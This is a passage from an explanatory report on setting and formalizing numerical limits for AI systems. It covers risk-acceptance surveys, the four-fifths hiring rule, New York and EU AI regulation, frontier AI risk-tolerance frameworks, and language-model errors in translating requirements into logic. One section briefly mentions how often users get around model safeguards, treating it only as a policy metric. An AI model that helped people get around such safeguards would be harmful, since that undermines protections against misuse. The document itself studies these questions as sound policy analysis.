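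Some of this may be a mistake in answering. *What makes risk acceptable?* (Fox-Glassman and Weber, 2016) repeated a 1978 study in which people said how many times safer various activities should be. On average, one group of Americans wanted motor vehicles to be 7.9 times safer and skiing 12.1 times safer, while another wanted 4.7 and 7.1 times. Yet both groups were content with handguns, which had the highest risk rating of the 30 items. These answers don't seem to reflect a considered policy. The study had only 75 participants, and they agreed weakly with one another.

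Ignorance of the current risk is a less convincing explanation for the Asian results, because respondents had just read the statistics. Fischhoff argues more convincingly that people accept courses of action rather than levels of risk. Someone who drives to work accepts the danger in order to get to their job, and can still want the road to be safer. The survey questions covered the danger but not the benefits of driving or the cost of making roads safer.

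The stated limit is therefore probably a real wish, but it doesn't show what people would refuse to live with. In the Planguage entry for the screening tool, it would belong under Goal rather than Minimum. Before using it as a constraint, an interviewer should point out how it differs from the person's own behavior. Fischhoff suggests asking people who seem to have ignored a risk whether they cared about it, whether they perceived it accurately, whether they thought about it at all, and whether they would make the same decision again.

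Treating the wish as a hard limit can do harm. A self-driving fleet that would kill 100 people per 10 million a year exceeds the limit of 22, so the country would keep its human drivers, who kill 850. Shariff and colleagues cite a RAND estimate that allowing self-driving cars once they are 10% safer than the average driver, rather than waiting until they are nearly perfect, would save hundreds of thousands of lives over 30 years. Liu and colleagues reply that crashes involving barely safer cars could turn people against the technology. They suggest looking for a middle ground and say their model is not meant for immediate use in regulation.

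Distrust may also explain part of the demand for extra safety. In two further experiments, Liu and colleagues described a human driver and a self-driving car as equally safe. People found the self-driving car's risk less acceptable, and their lower trust in it statistically accounted for the difference. Some may not have believed the safety figure. If so, they need better evidence or a smaller failure probability, since a stricter threshold wouldn't make the figure more reliable. An interviewer can separate doubt about the figure from a demand for more safety by asking, "If you were sure this figure was right, would you still want it to be lower?"

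### Why the answers move

People often have no limit in mind until someone asks for one, so they construct an answer from whatever the question provides. Fischhoff warns that an ordinary survey can then make fragmentary opinions look like deeply held values. He recommends spending more time with fewer people to help them understand the issue and reach a stable position. This gives the interviewer more influence, so he would balance biases rather than try to avoid them altogether.

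The starting point of a trade-off question is one such influence. In *Influenced from the start*, people valued states of health by trading length of life against quality. Moving the starting point from the lowest to the highest value shifted the average answer by 0.19, on a scale where 0 is equivalent to being dead and 1 is full health. The threshold technique also needs a starting point. For the screening tool, the interviewer could start half of the people at a gap of 2 points and the other half at 20. If the two halves give clearly different limits, the answers aren't ready to use in a formula.

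People also bring their own anchors. The median respondent in Shariff and colleagues' first survey believed that 66% of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did. Respondents who rated their own driving more highly set a higher standard for self-driving cars. In a later experiment, telling people about this common overconfidence lowered their self-ratings and the standard they set for human drivers, but had no significant effect on the standard they set for self-driving cars. Correcting a mistaken belief therefore does not always change a limit that seems to depend on it.

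People may also respond to the kind of harm and hardly notice the amount. Desvousges and colleagues (1993) asked separate groups how much they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds from dying in oil ponds. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88. Liu and colleagues' taxi ratings may show the same effect. Making the self-driving taxi five times as safe raised the acceptability of its risk by only about 0.6 points out of ten, although the two ratings came from different groups. Researchers can check for this by asking separate groups about limits of 1%, 5% and 10%. If the same share of each group accepts its limit, people are probably reacting to the harm in general.

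Wording can change people's answers even when the numbers are the same. Tversky and Kahneman (1981) described a disease expected to kill 600 people. When one program was described as saving 200 people for certain, 72% of respondents preferred it to a gamble with the same expected result. When the same program was described as leaving 400 people to die, only 22% chose it. In the screening example, saying that the tool invites 50% of qualified older applicants and 65% of younger ones sounds milder than saying that it rejects 50% and 35%. The older applicants are 1.4 times as likely as the younger ones to be rejected and 0.77 times as likely to be invited. An interviewer should show both versions and, if the person's limit changes, ask again.

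### When the answer is zero

Some people hold values they refuse to trade at all, which psychologists call protected values. A person who holds one is likely to say that no amount of harm is acceptable. *A Novel Application of Risk–Risk Tradeoffs in Occupational Health* reports on nurses who chose between a higher risk of asthma and a higher risk of infection. Of the 69 nurses, 32 switched to accepting the higher risk of asthma whenever the infection would end in death. Most would not accept even a small additional risk of death to avoid doubling their risk of asthma. This may be a refusal to trade lives, but someone who thinks death is vastly worse than asthma would make the same choice.

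People seem inclined to demand that AI make no errors. In *Women's perceptions and attitudes towards the use of AI in mammography*, Swedish women forgave radiologists for missing cancers because people make mistakes, but most expected AI to make none. As an inequality, this requires the share of missed cancers to be at most 0. Data from a finite number of patients can't prove that, so an algorithm would have to return No Solution Found. The clinic would then keep relying on radiologists, who would still miss some cancers.

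The interviewer should neither enter the zero nor quietly replace it with 0.1%. It's better to find out what the zero is about:

1. Ask whether it applies to an action or an outcome. "The tool must never reject anyone without giving a reason" can be an absolute rule, because software can block every such rejection. "It must never miss a qualified person" can't, because nobody knows for certain who is qualified.
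2. Describe the fallback. If the radiologists miss some cancers, ask whether the person would still prefer them to an AI that misses fewer.
3. Ask what makes the AI's errors worse. Two of the Swedish women feared that AI would repeat the same mistake across many patients. A limit on missed cancers in each group of patients would address part of that fear, as would a second reader.
4. If the person still says zero, record it as an objection to using the system.

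The fourth step matters because averaging would hide the objection. If nine people accept a 5% error rate and one person accepts no errors, the average is 4.5%, a limit that nobody chose and that still allows errors the tenth person rejected.

A demand for zero can also be reasonable. If an employer can easily do without the screening tool, an older applicant doesn't have to name a tolerable amount of discrimination. The interviewer may have just assumed that the employer would use some tool.

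### Estimating facts and setting limits

The answers to many questions about limits depend partly on factual beliefs. A radiographer who allows AI a 6.8% error rate may believe that humans are wrong 5% of the time, and might change the limit after learning that the real figure is 10–14%. The interviewer should settle such facts before asking for a limit. Where data are missing, it can help to use structured expert elicitation, a formal procedure for turning experts' judgments about an unknown quantity into a probability distribution.

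Suppose nobody knows what share of older applicants give up on the online form. In the Sheffield method, several experts review the same evidence. Each then privately gives a plausible range for the share, along with a median and quartiles, and a facilitator fits a distribution to each person's answers. The experts compare and discuss these distributions, then agree on a single distribution that represents what a rational, impartial observer might believe after hearing the discussion.

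Cooke's method weights experts' estimates by their performance on a test instead of asking the experts to agree at the end. Experts give a median and a 90% range for the unknown share and for several "seed" questions, whose answers the analysts already know. For instance, the analysts might have exact dropout figures from other employers' forms. Experts get more weight if their ranges are narrow and contain the true answers about 90% of the time. An expert whose narrow ranges often miss the true answers may get no weight.

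Neither method can determine what share of dropouts is too large. Cooke's weights depend on seed questions with true answers, and "how much unfairness is acceptable?" has no true answer. An expert who predicts dropout rates accurately has no special authority to decide how many older people an employer may lose. The Sheffield method's impartial observer can weigh evidence about the form, but a rejected applicant and an employer may agree on all the evidence and still want different limits.

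Fischhoff makes the same distinction in regulation. Political judgment, with input from representative citizens, should determine which trade-offs are acceptable, and scientists should judge whether a particular technology meets that standard. In the screening example, experts could estimate that between 8% and 20% of older applicants give up on the form. The applicants and the employer would then have to decide whether 10% is too many.

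## Using limits that law and regulators have set

Some laws and regulations already set a numerical limit, while others supply only part of a constraint. The US four-fifths rule provides both a quantity to measure and a limit on it. New York City makes employers publish nearly the same quantity but sets no limit. The European Union's AI Act mostly states its requirements in words, such as an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and leaves the numbers to the company that builds the system.

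Anyone who borrows a legal limit should also check what happens when a system crosses it. Some numbers only prompt an investigation.

### The four-fifths rule

In 1978 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces US law against job discrimination, and three other federal agencies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. The Guidelines address adverse impact, also called disparate impact, which occurs when a hiring practice disadvantages one group more than others, whether or not the employer intended it.

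*The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (Watkins, McKenna and Chen, 2022) reprints the rule in full. The rule compares each group's selection rate with the highest group's rate. The agencies usually treat a rate below four-fifths (80%) of the highest as a sign of adverse impact, and usually don't treat a rate above four-fifths that way.

In the screening example, the tool invites 30% of older applicants and 50% of younger ones. The ratio is 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.60, which is below 0.80. As a constraint, $g$ is 0.80 minus the ratio, or +0.20. To reach 0.80, the tool would have to invite 40 more older applicants, raising their rate to 40%. The example uses only the Guidelines' arithmetic, because the Guidelines cover race, sex and ethnic groups and expressly exclude age.

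A limit on the ratio of two rates and a limit on their difference can give different results. The four-fifths rule matches a ten-point limit when the higher rate is 50%, because four-fifths of 50% is 40%. If a tool invites 5% of one group and 3% of another, the ratio is 0.60, which fails the rule, but the gap is only two points. If it invites 90% and 75%, the ratio is 0.83, which passes, but the gap is 15 points.

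The rest of the Guidelines paragraph is mostly exceptions. A ratio below 0.80 may not count if it rests on small numbers and isn't statistically significant. Suppose an employer invites five of ten younger applicants and three of ten older ones. The ratio is 0.60, as before, but if the tool treated both groups alike, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 65% of the time. When the numbers are this small, the agencies may look at a longer period or at how the same procedure worked elsewhere. In the screening example, with its 1,000 applications, the gap is more than six times its standard error, so chance is a very poor explanation.

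A ratio above 0.80 can still count as adverse impact if the difference is significant "in both statistical and practical terms". A large employer might invite 50% of 20,000 applicants from one group and 45% of 20,000 from another. The ratio is 0.90, but the second group receives 1,000 fewer invitations, and chance is very unlikely to explain a gap that large.

Two other provisions cover problems that a ratio can't detect. A smaller difference may count as adverse impact if the employer's actions discouraged one group from applying. For example, a menu of graduation years that begins in 1995 might discourage older people. And if an employer has not kept the required data and employs few people from a group, the agencies may infer adverse impact from the missing records. It is sensible to copy this rule into a constraint, because otherwise an employer can pass by not collecting data.

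The four-fifths rule is a screen that helps agencies decide which cases deserve attention. Watkins and colleagues describe it as a tool for regulators who have limited resources and work outside court. Courts give more weight to significance tests, and a ratio below 0.80 is neither necessary nor sufficient for them to find disparate impact.

The statute behind the Guidelines, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, requires much more than a ratio. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a US Justice Department opinion, sets out the three steps of a case:

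1. The person suing shows that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer may then show that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
3. If the employer succeeds, the person suing can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact.

The second step matters in the screening example because even a perfect tool, inviting exactly the qualified people in each age group, would have a ratio of 0.75 and fail the four-fifths rule. An employer using it would have a strong defense, provided that "qualified" describes what the job needs.

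### How software turned the rule into a definition

Watkins and colleagues trace how computer scientists lost most of this. The key text is *Certifying and Removing Disparate Impact* by Feldman and colleagues (2015), which says that a data set "has disparate impact" if

$$\frac{\Pr(\text{favorable decision} \mid \text{minority})}{\Pr(\text{favorable decision} \mid \text{majority})} \le 0.8$$

To get from the Guidelines to this formula, someone has to change the rule several times:

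| Change | What it loses |
|---|---|
| A low ratio no longer counts as evidence of disparate impact but defines it | The agencies' judgment, significance testing and the business-necessity defense |
| "Selection rate" becomes the rate of any favorable outcome | The restriction to employment decisions |
| "Race, sex, or ethnic group" becomes an attribute with two values | Comparisons among several groups |
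| The group with the highest rate becomes the majority group | The original reference group |
| The formula applies to whatever data set is at hand | The choice of a relevant population |

Changing the reference group can reverse a result. Suppose a tool invites 40% of 600 applicants from the majority group, 60% of 200 from a second group and 36% of 200 from a third. Under the Guidelines, the second group is the reference, and both of the others fall short, with ratios of 0.67 and 0.60. With the majority as the reference, the third group's ratio is 0.90 and the tool passes. If an analyst merges the two smaller groups to make the attribute binary, their combined rate is 48%, which is higher than the majority's and hides the third group's low rate.

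The choice of population matters just as much. Watkins and colleagues give the example of women's chances of becoming firefighters in Brooklyn, which could be compared against the people of Brooklyn or of all New York City. Courts decide this case by case, and some claims have failed because the population was too broad. A program that takes in a data set treats its rows as the right population.

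Several fairness toolkits, software packages for checking models, spread the simplified version. Audit-AI's documentation called 0.80 "the legal requirement enforced by the EEOC". IBM's AI Fairness 360 used the threshold in a tutorial on medical spending. Aequitas used a range of 0.8 to 1.25 for other measures too, including false positive rates. The false positive rates in the screening example are 10% and 20%, a ratio of 0.5, so the screening tool would fail this test even though it met the ten-point limit.

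Watkins and colleagues praise Microsoft's Fairlearn for suggesting no threshold and avoiding the name "disparate impact". But they found a data scientist who looked for a threshold in Fairlearn, didn't find one, and took 0.8 from IBM's toolkit instead. People want a threshold, and removing a bad one from the software doesn't help them choose a better one.

These observations date from February 2022, and the toolkits may have changed since. The critique contains a small mistranslation of its own. For a two-sided version of the rule, it gives an upper limit of $1/(1-\tau)$, which is 5 when $\tau$ is 0.8. The limit should be $1/\tau$, or 1.25, as in the toolkits.

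Someone who wants to limit unequal selection can still reasonably choose the ratio, with 0.80 as the threshold. But it is wrong to tell an employer that passing this test means complying with the law, or that failing it means breaking the law.

### Federal enforcement in 2026

US federal agencies have been withdrawing from disparate-impact cases. In April 2025, President Trump ordered the EEOC and other agencies to give these cases lower priority, according to JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026). The CHRO Association's *EEOC Moves to Repeal Longstanding Safe Harbor for Voluntary Affirmative Action Plans* reports that the EEOC has closed investigations into disparate-impact claims. Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases* reports that the Federal Trade Commission has also given up such cases.

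In an opinion issued on June 9, 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel said the Guidelines are unconstitutional because they allow liability for unequal results without regard to the employer's likely intent. It also argued that this pushes employers toward quotas, since an employer who fears a lawsuit over a statistic can change the statistic by hiring or promoting to meet a target. Its main example was New Haven's fire department, which threw out a promotion exam after white firefighters did better on it than others. The Supreme Court ruled in 2009 that throwing out the results was itself discrimination.

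The opinion would reduce disparate-impact law to a way of detecting probable intentional discrimination. An employer would only have to show that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose. The Guidelines call for far more, including validation studies with 19 to 34 "essential" items of documentation. *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (Burrows, 2026) defends the older approach. Burrows, a former EEOC chair, says the legal question is whether a screening device measures what the job requires, and that this question applies to software just as it did to paper tests.

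The opinion states the executive branch's view, and courts may disagree, but it affects how an employer should use an elicited constraint. If changing a hiring process to alter its racial balance is intentional discrimination, as the opinion says, then training a screening tool to keep selection rates by race within a limit could also be unlawful. Measuring the rates and investigating any large gap looks safer than building the limit into the algorithm. The opinion expressly leaves out age claims, so it doesn't settle anything for the older applicants suing Workday.

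National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) reports that the EEOC planned a final rule for November 2026 that would rescind the Guidelines from January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that a proposal to rescind decades-old hiring guidelines, evidently the same ones, went to the White House for review. On the EEOC's timetable, the four-fifths rule remains in effect in December 2026 but may be rescinded the following month.

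Rescission would leave Title VII in force. As National Law Review points out, private plaintiffs and state agencies could still bring disparate-impact claims, and employers would lose the accepted method of defending their selection procedures. The 0.80 ratio may then survive mainly in software whose developers misunderstood it.

### New York City's ratio without a limit

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, requires an independent audit of certain automated hiring tools within the year before an employer uses them. The employer must publish a summary with selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. An impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group. The city thus kept the reference group that the toolkits dropped. For tools that give scores, the audit uses the share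 of each group that scores above the median instead of the selection rate.

Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.60 and keep using the tool without violating it, though the figure might help someone suing under another law. Local Law 144 also doesn't require ratios by age, so the older applicants in the screening example wouldn't learn from the audit how the tool treats their age group.

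Publication was supposed to create pressure, but few employers have published anything. For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that the law requires for applicants. The law covers only tools that largely determine a decision, and each employer judges whether its own tool does. So an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer is violating the law, has no such tool, or has decided that its tool doesn't count.

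The New York State Comptroller's audit *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025) found that the city had done little to resolve this uncertainty. The responsible department relied on complaints and received only two in two years. It reviewed 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance, while the state's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. Defining a ratio clearly has little effect if employers can decide whether to calculate it.

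### What the EU AI Act asks providers to measure

The EU AI Act treats software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk. Its requirements for high-risk systems mention measurement repeatedly but set hardly any numerical limits. The provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, must test it against metrics and probabilistic thresholds chosen in advance to suit the system's purpose. The system must be appropriately accurate, and its instructions must state how accurate it is and by which metrics. Training data must be sufficiently representative, and the provider must judge the remaining risk acceptable.

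So the Act requires a threshold but doesn't set one. A provider could decide that its screening tool may have a 15-point gap in false negative rates, record the reasons and test the tool against that figure. A regulator could object that the figure is inappropriate, but would have to argue about what "appropriate" means. The Act doesn't require the provider to ask job applicants what gap they would accept.

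Technical standards are meant to fill in some of the detail. The European Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write them, and a provider that follows the finished standards can presume it meets the corresponding requirements. The bodies missed their original deadline of April 2025. The first draft to reach public consultation, that October, covered quality management, which is about a company's procedures. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules from August 2026 to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring.

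Even finished standards are unlikely to include a universal limit. They can specify how to calculate an error rate and report its uncertainty, but the same limit would hardly suit hiring, credit scoring and border control, so someone will still have to choose one for each use.

### Risk tolerance for the most advanced models

For the most capable general-purpose models, the main concern is catastrophic harm, such as help with biological weapons. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) proposes that developers start by setting a risk tolerance, a level of risk they commit not to exceed. Eventually, they would express it as probability times severity per unit of time. Until that is feasible, they would set a numerical limit on the probability of a harm described in words, for example at most a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone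 to damage critical infrastructure.

These two forms limit different things. A guaranteed loss of $10 million a year and a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of losing $10 billion have the same product of probability and damage, $10 million, but many people would accept the first and refuse the second. Campos and colleagues also give a template that keeps the chance of a given amount of damage below a set level. It can distinguish the two cases, so it is probably better for a constraint about catastrophes.

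Nobody can measure such a probability directly before a disaster. Campos and colleagues therefore translate the tolerance into pairs of measurable thresholds, one for a sign of danger, such as a model's success at certain hacking tasks, and one for protection, such as how reliably safeguards block misuse. If a model crosses the first threshold, its safeguards must meet the second. They link the thresholds to the tolerance using a model of how harm could occur, with experts estimating the steps. If those estimates are wrong, a developer can comply with both thresholds and still exceed the tolerance.

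Campos and colleagues say that regulators should set the risk tolerance through democratically legitimate processes. They point to aviation, where the US Federal Aviation Administration limits catastrophic failures to fewer than one per billion flight hours, or one in about 114,000 years of continuous flight. The public's answers about acceptable risk could inform this process, although they change with the wording of the question. Until regulators act, Campos and colleagues want developers to state their own tolerances and consult the public about them.

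Developers had barely begun to do this by December 2025. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the published safety policies of twelve companies on 65 criteria. The median overall score was 18%, and the highest was Anthropic's 34%. No company stated its risk tolerance as a product of probability and severity, and almost all scored zero on seeking outside guidance or public input about that tolerance.

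Some policies contained numbers. OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but didn't say what probability of it would be acceptable. Its threshold for AI that improves itself was a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or less on quantitative danger thresholds, often because they used phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without quantifying them. None set a measurable limit on how often users may get around a model's safeguards.

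There are reasons to be cautious about the scores. The researchers worked at SaferAI, which also produced the framework they scored companies against and helped write the policy of G42, which came third. They scored what companies had written, so a careful company with a vague document would score badly. They also had to use judgment, though they published their reasons for all 780 scores. The absence of a probability or a public consultation is easier to verify than an overall score of 18% or 34%, and it matters more here.

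Companies may also have a reason to keep their policies vague. Under a California law, SB 53, a large developer can be fined up to $1 million for violating its own policy. A violation of "jailbreaks must succeed less than 1% of the time" is much easier to prove than a violation of "we may consider additional safeguards as appropriate". A law that punishes companies for breaking commitments, without requiring those commitments to be specific, could lead them to make weaker ones.

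### Fixed numbers or standards in words

The case for fixed numbers is strongest where many people have to apply the same limit with little effort. An employer can calculate a selection ratio before using a tool, and an applicant's lawyer can repeat the calculation. Neither knows what a standard such as "business necessity" requires until a court decides. The EEOC, in its Guidelines, and the Office of Legal Counsel interpret that phrase so differently that a tool could fail under one interpretation and easily pass under the other. Loosening a limit from 0.80 to 0.70 is also harder to overlook than interpreting "appropriate" more loosely.

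But a number is easier to game. The employer in the screening example could reach a ratio of 0.80 by inviting 40 more unqualified older applicants and rejecting them all after the interview. The ratio would improve, but a reviewer asking whether the tool shuts out qualified older people would notice the trick. A good tool can also fail a fixed numerical limit, as the perfect one would fail the four-fifths rule.

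Exceptions make a numerical limit fairer but less predictable. The Guidelines' exception for small samples depends on statistical significance, and valid tests can disagree about that. In a San Francisco case that Watkins and colleagues cite, one side's expert used Fisher's exact test and found no significant disparity, while the other side's expert used a chi-square test and found one. When this happens, the court has to judge which test suits the facts, much as it would have to use judgment to apply a standard written in words.

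Under the original four-fifths rule, regulators combined the two approaches fairly well, using a number to pick which cases deserved attention and a standard to decide the outcome. An employer could do the same with an elicited limit by suspending the tool if the ratio fell below 0.80, until reviewers had examined whether its criteria measure what the job requires and whether another method would work as well with less impact. An analyst can write the trigger as an inequality, but the reviewers' questions have to stay in words. The employer also shouldn't choose all the reviewers, because a company that judges whether its own practice is a business necessity will usually conclude that it is.

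## Writing the sentence as a formula

Once people have agreed on a measure and a limit, someone still has to turn their sentence into a formula that a computer can check. Words such as "if", "until" and "unless" have more than one logical meaning. Whoever writes the formula has to pick one, often without noticing the choice.

### Does "if" also mean "only if"?

Suppose a charity wants a chatbot to follow this rule: "If a user mentions self-harm, show the helpline." The rule requires the helpline to appear after a mention of self-harm, but it is ambiguous when nobody has mentioned it. The rule may not cover that case, or "if" may also mean "only if", so that the helpline must not appear.

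Fischbach, Frattini and colleagues (2021), in *How Do Practitioners Interpret Conditionals in Requirements?*, asked 104 people who work with software requirements this kind of question. For each of 12 conditional sentences, participants said what happens if the condition does not occur. In 51% of the 1,248 answers, they said the sentence doesn't define this. In 46.9%, they said the consequence doesn't occur either. In the other 2.1%, they said the consequence occurs anyway, which the researchers took as a sign of careless reading.

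People disagreed even when they knew the subject. Four of the sentences described an automatic car door, which everyone presumably understood, and 54.3% of the answers about it included "only if" while 45% did not. For four sentences about aerospace systems, slightly more answers left it out than included it. Years of experience made no detectable difference.

People also disagreed about the timing implied by "if" and "when", though they mostly agreed that "while" means at the same time. For one sentence with "when", 34 people thought the consequence happens at the same time as the condition, 43 immediately afterwards, and 19 at some later point. On both questions together, more than half of the participants chose the same reading for only two of the 12 sentences. Nearly all participants worked in Germany and were not native English speakers, so the exact split could differ in other groups.

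The two readings of the helpline rule lead to different tests. Suppose the charity has 10,000 test conversations, 200 of which mention self-harm, and allows each kind of error at a rate of up to 3%. The chatbot shows the helpline in 196 of those 200 conversations and in 490 of the other 9,800. On the first reading, a tester checks only the 200. The helpline is missing from 2% of them, so $g$ is −0.01 and the chatbot passes. On the second reading, the tester also checks the other 9,800. The helpline appears in 5% of these, so $g$ for this second test is +0.02 and the chatbot fails. A chatbot that showed the helpline in every reply would make no errors on the first reading but would still fail on the second.

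The charity might have good reasons for either reading. "Only if" would keep the helpline from appearing under homework questions, where users may learn to ignore it. But it would also hide the helpline from someone who says there is no point in going on and never mentions self-harm. Fischbach and colleagues recommend asking whoever wrote a requirement whether the negative case also holds, and writing the answer into the requirement.

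### Stating when something must happen

Ordinary "if" and "and" cannot express the timing of the helpline. Engineers often use linear temporal logic for this, a notation for rules about a sequence of steps. In a conversation, each message could be a step. The logic adds four main words to the usual ones:

| Word | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Always | The condition holds at every step from now on. |
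| Eventually | The condition holds at least once, now or later. |
| Next | The condition holds at the following step. |
| Until | A second condition eventually holds, and the first holds at every step before that. |

With $\mathbf{G}$ for "always" and $\mathbf{X}$ for "next", the helpline rule could be

$$\mathbf{G}(\text{mention} \rightarrow \mathbf{X}\ \text{helpline})$$

which means that whenever a user's message mentions self-harm, the chatbot's next message shows the helpline. This formula decides whether a single conversation breaks the rule. To get a behavioral constraint, someone can define $g$ as the share of conversations that break it, minus a threshold.

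"Eventually" would be a poor choice here because the standard logic assumes that a sequence never ends. No conversation log could prove that the chatbot broke the rule, since the helpline might still appear after the log ends. Checking the rule against data requires a deadline, such as "before the conversation ends" or "within two replies".

Writing such formulas is hard even for people with training. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) asked students who had just studied the logic and researchers who had seen it before to translate English rules into formulas. The students got 47% of their formulas wrong, as did a second, smaller group who explained their reasoning aloud. The researchers got 28% wrong. All three groups made fewer mistakes when translating formulas into English.

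The most common error was leaving out "always". Without it, the helpline formula applies only to the first message. If a user mentions self-harm in the fifth message and the chatbot ignores it, the conversation still satisfies the formula. Some students also assumed that nothing changes unless the formula requires it, for instance that a light stays on once it has come on. Others wrote that a light must always be red until it is not red, which is impossible. An algorithm given a constraint like that would return No Solution Found however much data it had.

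Greenman and colleagues accepted some formulas they hadn't intended as reasonable readings of the English. For "Blue will turn on", for example, some participants required the blue light to be off first.

Specialists make these errors too. Greenman and colleagues began their project after hearing a roboticist introduce the logic with a mistake that neither the speaker nor the rest of the audience noticed. Fischbach and colleagues seem to have made one as well. To express "only if", they add a formula that, in the helpline example, would mean that if any step has no mention of self-harm, the helpline can't appear from that step on. A conversation that opens with "hello" could then never show the helpline, even if the user mentioned self-harm a minute later. They presumably meant that the helpline stays hidden until the first mention.

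A nurse or a careers adviser should therefore not have to write these formulas. But an engineer who writes them instead may make the same mistakes, and knows less about what the rule is for.

### Where language models go wrong

The simplest way to do this translation with a language model is to give it the sentence and ask for the formula. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification*, tried this with GPT-4o on 112 requirements for spacecraft systems. The model identified 98.5% of the individual facts, such as which mode a system was in, but only 49 of its formulas were correct. Most of the errors came from combining the facts.

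One requirement was that a navigation system use a weighted average of two sensor modules unless it switched to a single module or the GPS signal returned. Ma and colleagues read "unless" as "until one of these happens". GPT-4o instead added "not in single-module mode" and "no GPS signal" to the conditions that trigger the rule. Its formula was syntactically valid, so a syntax checker would not have caught the difference.

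Accuracy rose to 88.4% when Ma and colleagues had the model only break the sentence into a tree of conditions and relations, and used fixed rules to turn the tree into a formula. They blamed all 13 remaining wrong formulas on sentences that were vague or left out context. For example, one requirement said that a control system should adjust its heading "as soon as possible". The model translated this as "eventually", which allows any delay. Ma and colleagues say the right translation was "at the next step", which may well be what the engineers meant, but a reader can't tell that from the sentence. When experts saw the trees as diagrams, they corrected all 13 formulas within ten minutes.

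Models also leave out requirements. For *Towards an Agentic LLM-based Approach to Requirement Formalization from Unstructured Specifications*, Tagliaferro, Guindani and colleagues (2026) wrote 71 reference requirements by hand from descriptions of three robot scenarios, such as delivering coffee in an office. Given the same descriptions, Gemini 3.1 Pro missed 28 of the requirements (60.6% recall). It captured the main sequence of tasks but often dropped prerequisites and conditions for detecting failure. In one scenario it omitted battery charge and human fatigue. It also added plausible requirements that were not in the text, such as a safe following distance.

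Tagliaferro and colleagues then tested two later stages separately, each with correct input. The model kept 94.2% of the requirements that it could express formally, and 77.8% of its final formulas were correct. If errors at the three stages were independent, about 44% of the requirements would be correct at the end of the whole process. This is a rough estimate, partly because another language model judged many of the matches.

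An omitted requirement is harder to notice than a wrong one because there is no formula to inspect. A person who reviews the formulas one by one could approve them all and still miss a condition they cared about. The reviewer should instead go through the original statement and check that each part appears in the formulas.

The errors most relevant to numerical limits come from a study of business analysis questions. In *Bridging Natural Language and Interactive What-If Interfaces via LLM-Generated Declarative Specifications*, Gathani, Zeng and colleagues (2026) gave three models 405 questions, such as how to raise revenue without exceeding a given marketing budget. The models had to translate each question into a form with separate fields for the goal, the limits and the subset of data. Only 52.42% of the 1,215 results were correct. Some of the incorrect results reversed an inequality, with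 "at least" in place of "at most". Others put a limit on revenue when the question limited spending, or defined a subset of the data and never applied it.

Of the 578 wrong results, 520 still ran and produced plausible output. In the screening example, a reversed sign would turn "the gap is at most ten points" into "the gap is at least ten points". The tool with a gap of 15 points would pass, and a tool with a gap of 2 points would fail. Anyone can catch this particular error by running the formula on an imaginary tool that rejects everyone over 50, which will pass only if the sign is wrong.

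The models were not good at finding such errors. When Gathani and colleagues asked whether a result contained a mistake, the models were right 64% of the time and raised too many false alarms. But when the prompt described the specific kind of error, the models could often repair it, which brought the share of correct results to 80.42%. At least with these models, people are still needed to find the errors.

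People also had trouble interpreting the questions. Two members of the research team independently wrote down what each question meant and at first disagreed on 179 of the 405, or 44%. Models newer than GPT-4o probably make fewer logical errors, but they still can't tell which meaning was intended when a sentence is ambiguous.

### Guarantees on the translation

Some researchers have tried to limit how often a translation is wrong. Sundarsingh, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ConformalNL2LTL*, describe a program that translates instructions for a robot and asks for help when it is uncertain. It builds the formula one piece at a time, where a piece is either an operator such as "always" or a fact such as "the robot has picked up box 1":

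1. The program asks a language model ten times for the next piece and counts how often each answer comes up.
2. It keeps every answer that comes up often enough. If there is only one, it adds that piece to the formula.
3. If there are several, it asks a second model in the same way and keeps the answers that pass for both models.
4. If several still remain, the user chooses one. If the right answer is not among them, the user stops the translation, which counts as a failure.

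The program sets its cutoff with a technique called conformal prediction, using a calibration set of 200 instructions for which the researchers already had the correct formulas. For a target of 95%, it sets the cutoff just low enough that the correct pieces would have survived every step for at least 191 of the 200. If new instructions resemble those in the calibration set, their correct formulas should survive at least 95% of the time.

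| Target | Success, similar instructions | Formulas that needed the user | Success, unfamiliar instructions | Formulas that needed the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 94.4% | 0% | 79.5% | 3.5% |
| 97% | 96.8% | 2.5% | 80.5% | 4% |
| 99% | 99.2% | 4% | 84.5% | 6% |

For similar instructions, the program came very close to its targets and rarely needed help. Without the second model, 30% to 36.5% of the formulas needed the user's help at least once, with roughly the same success.

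The unfamiliar instructions were about relaying messages, answering people's questions and exploring, whereas the calibration set was about deliveries. With the 99% target, the program failed on 15.5% of the unfamiliar instructions but consulted the user on only 6%, so at least 9.5% of the translations failed without the program consulting the user. A low rate of questions is therefore no evidence that a translation is right.

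Another assumption is that the user always picks the right piece when the program offers it. This is doubtful for a non-expert, since some of the pieces are logical operators. Greenman and colleagues' students got almost half of their formulas wrong, even though they had taken a course.

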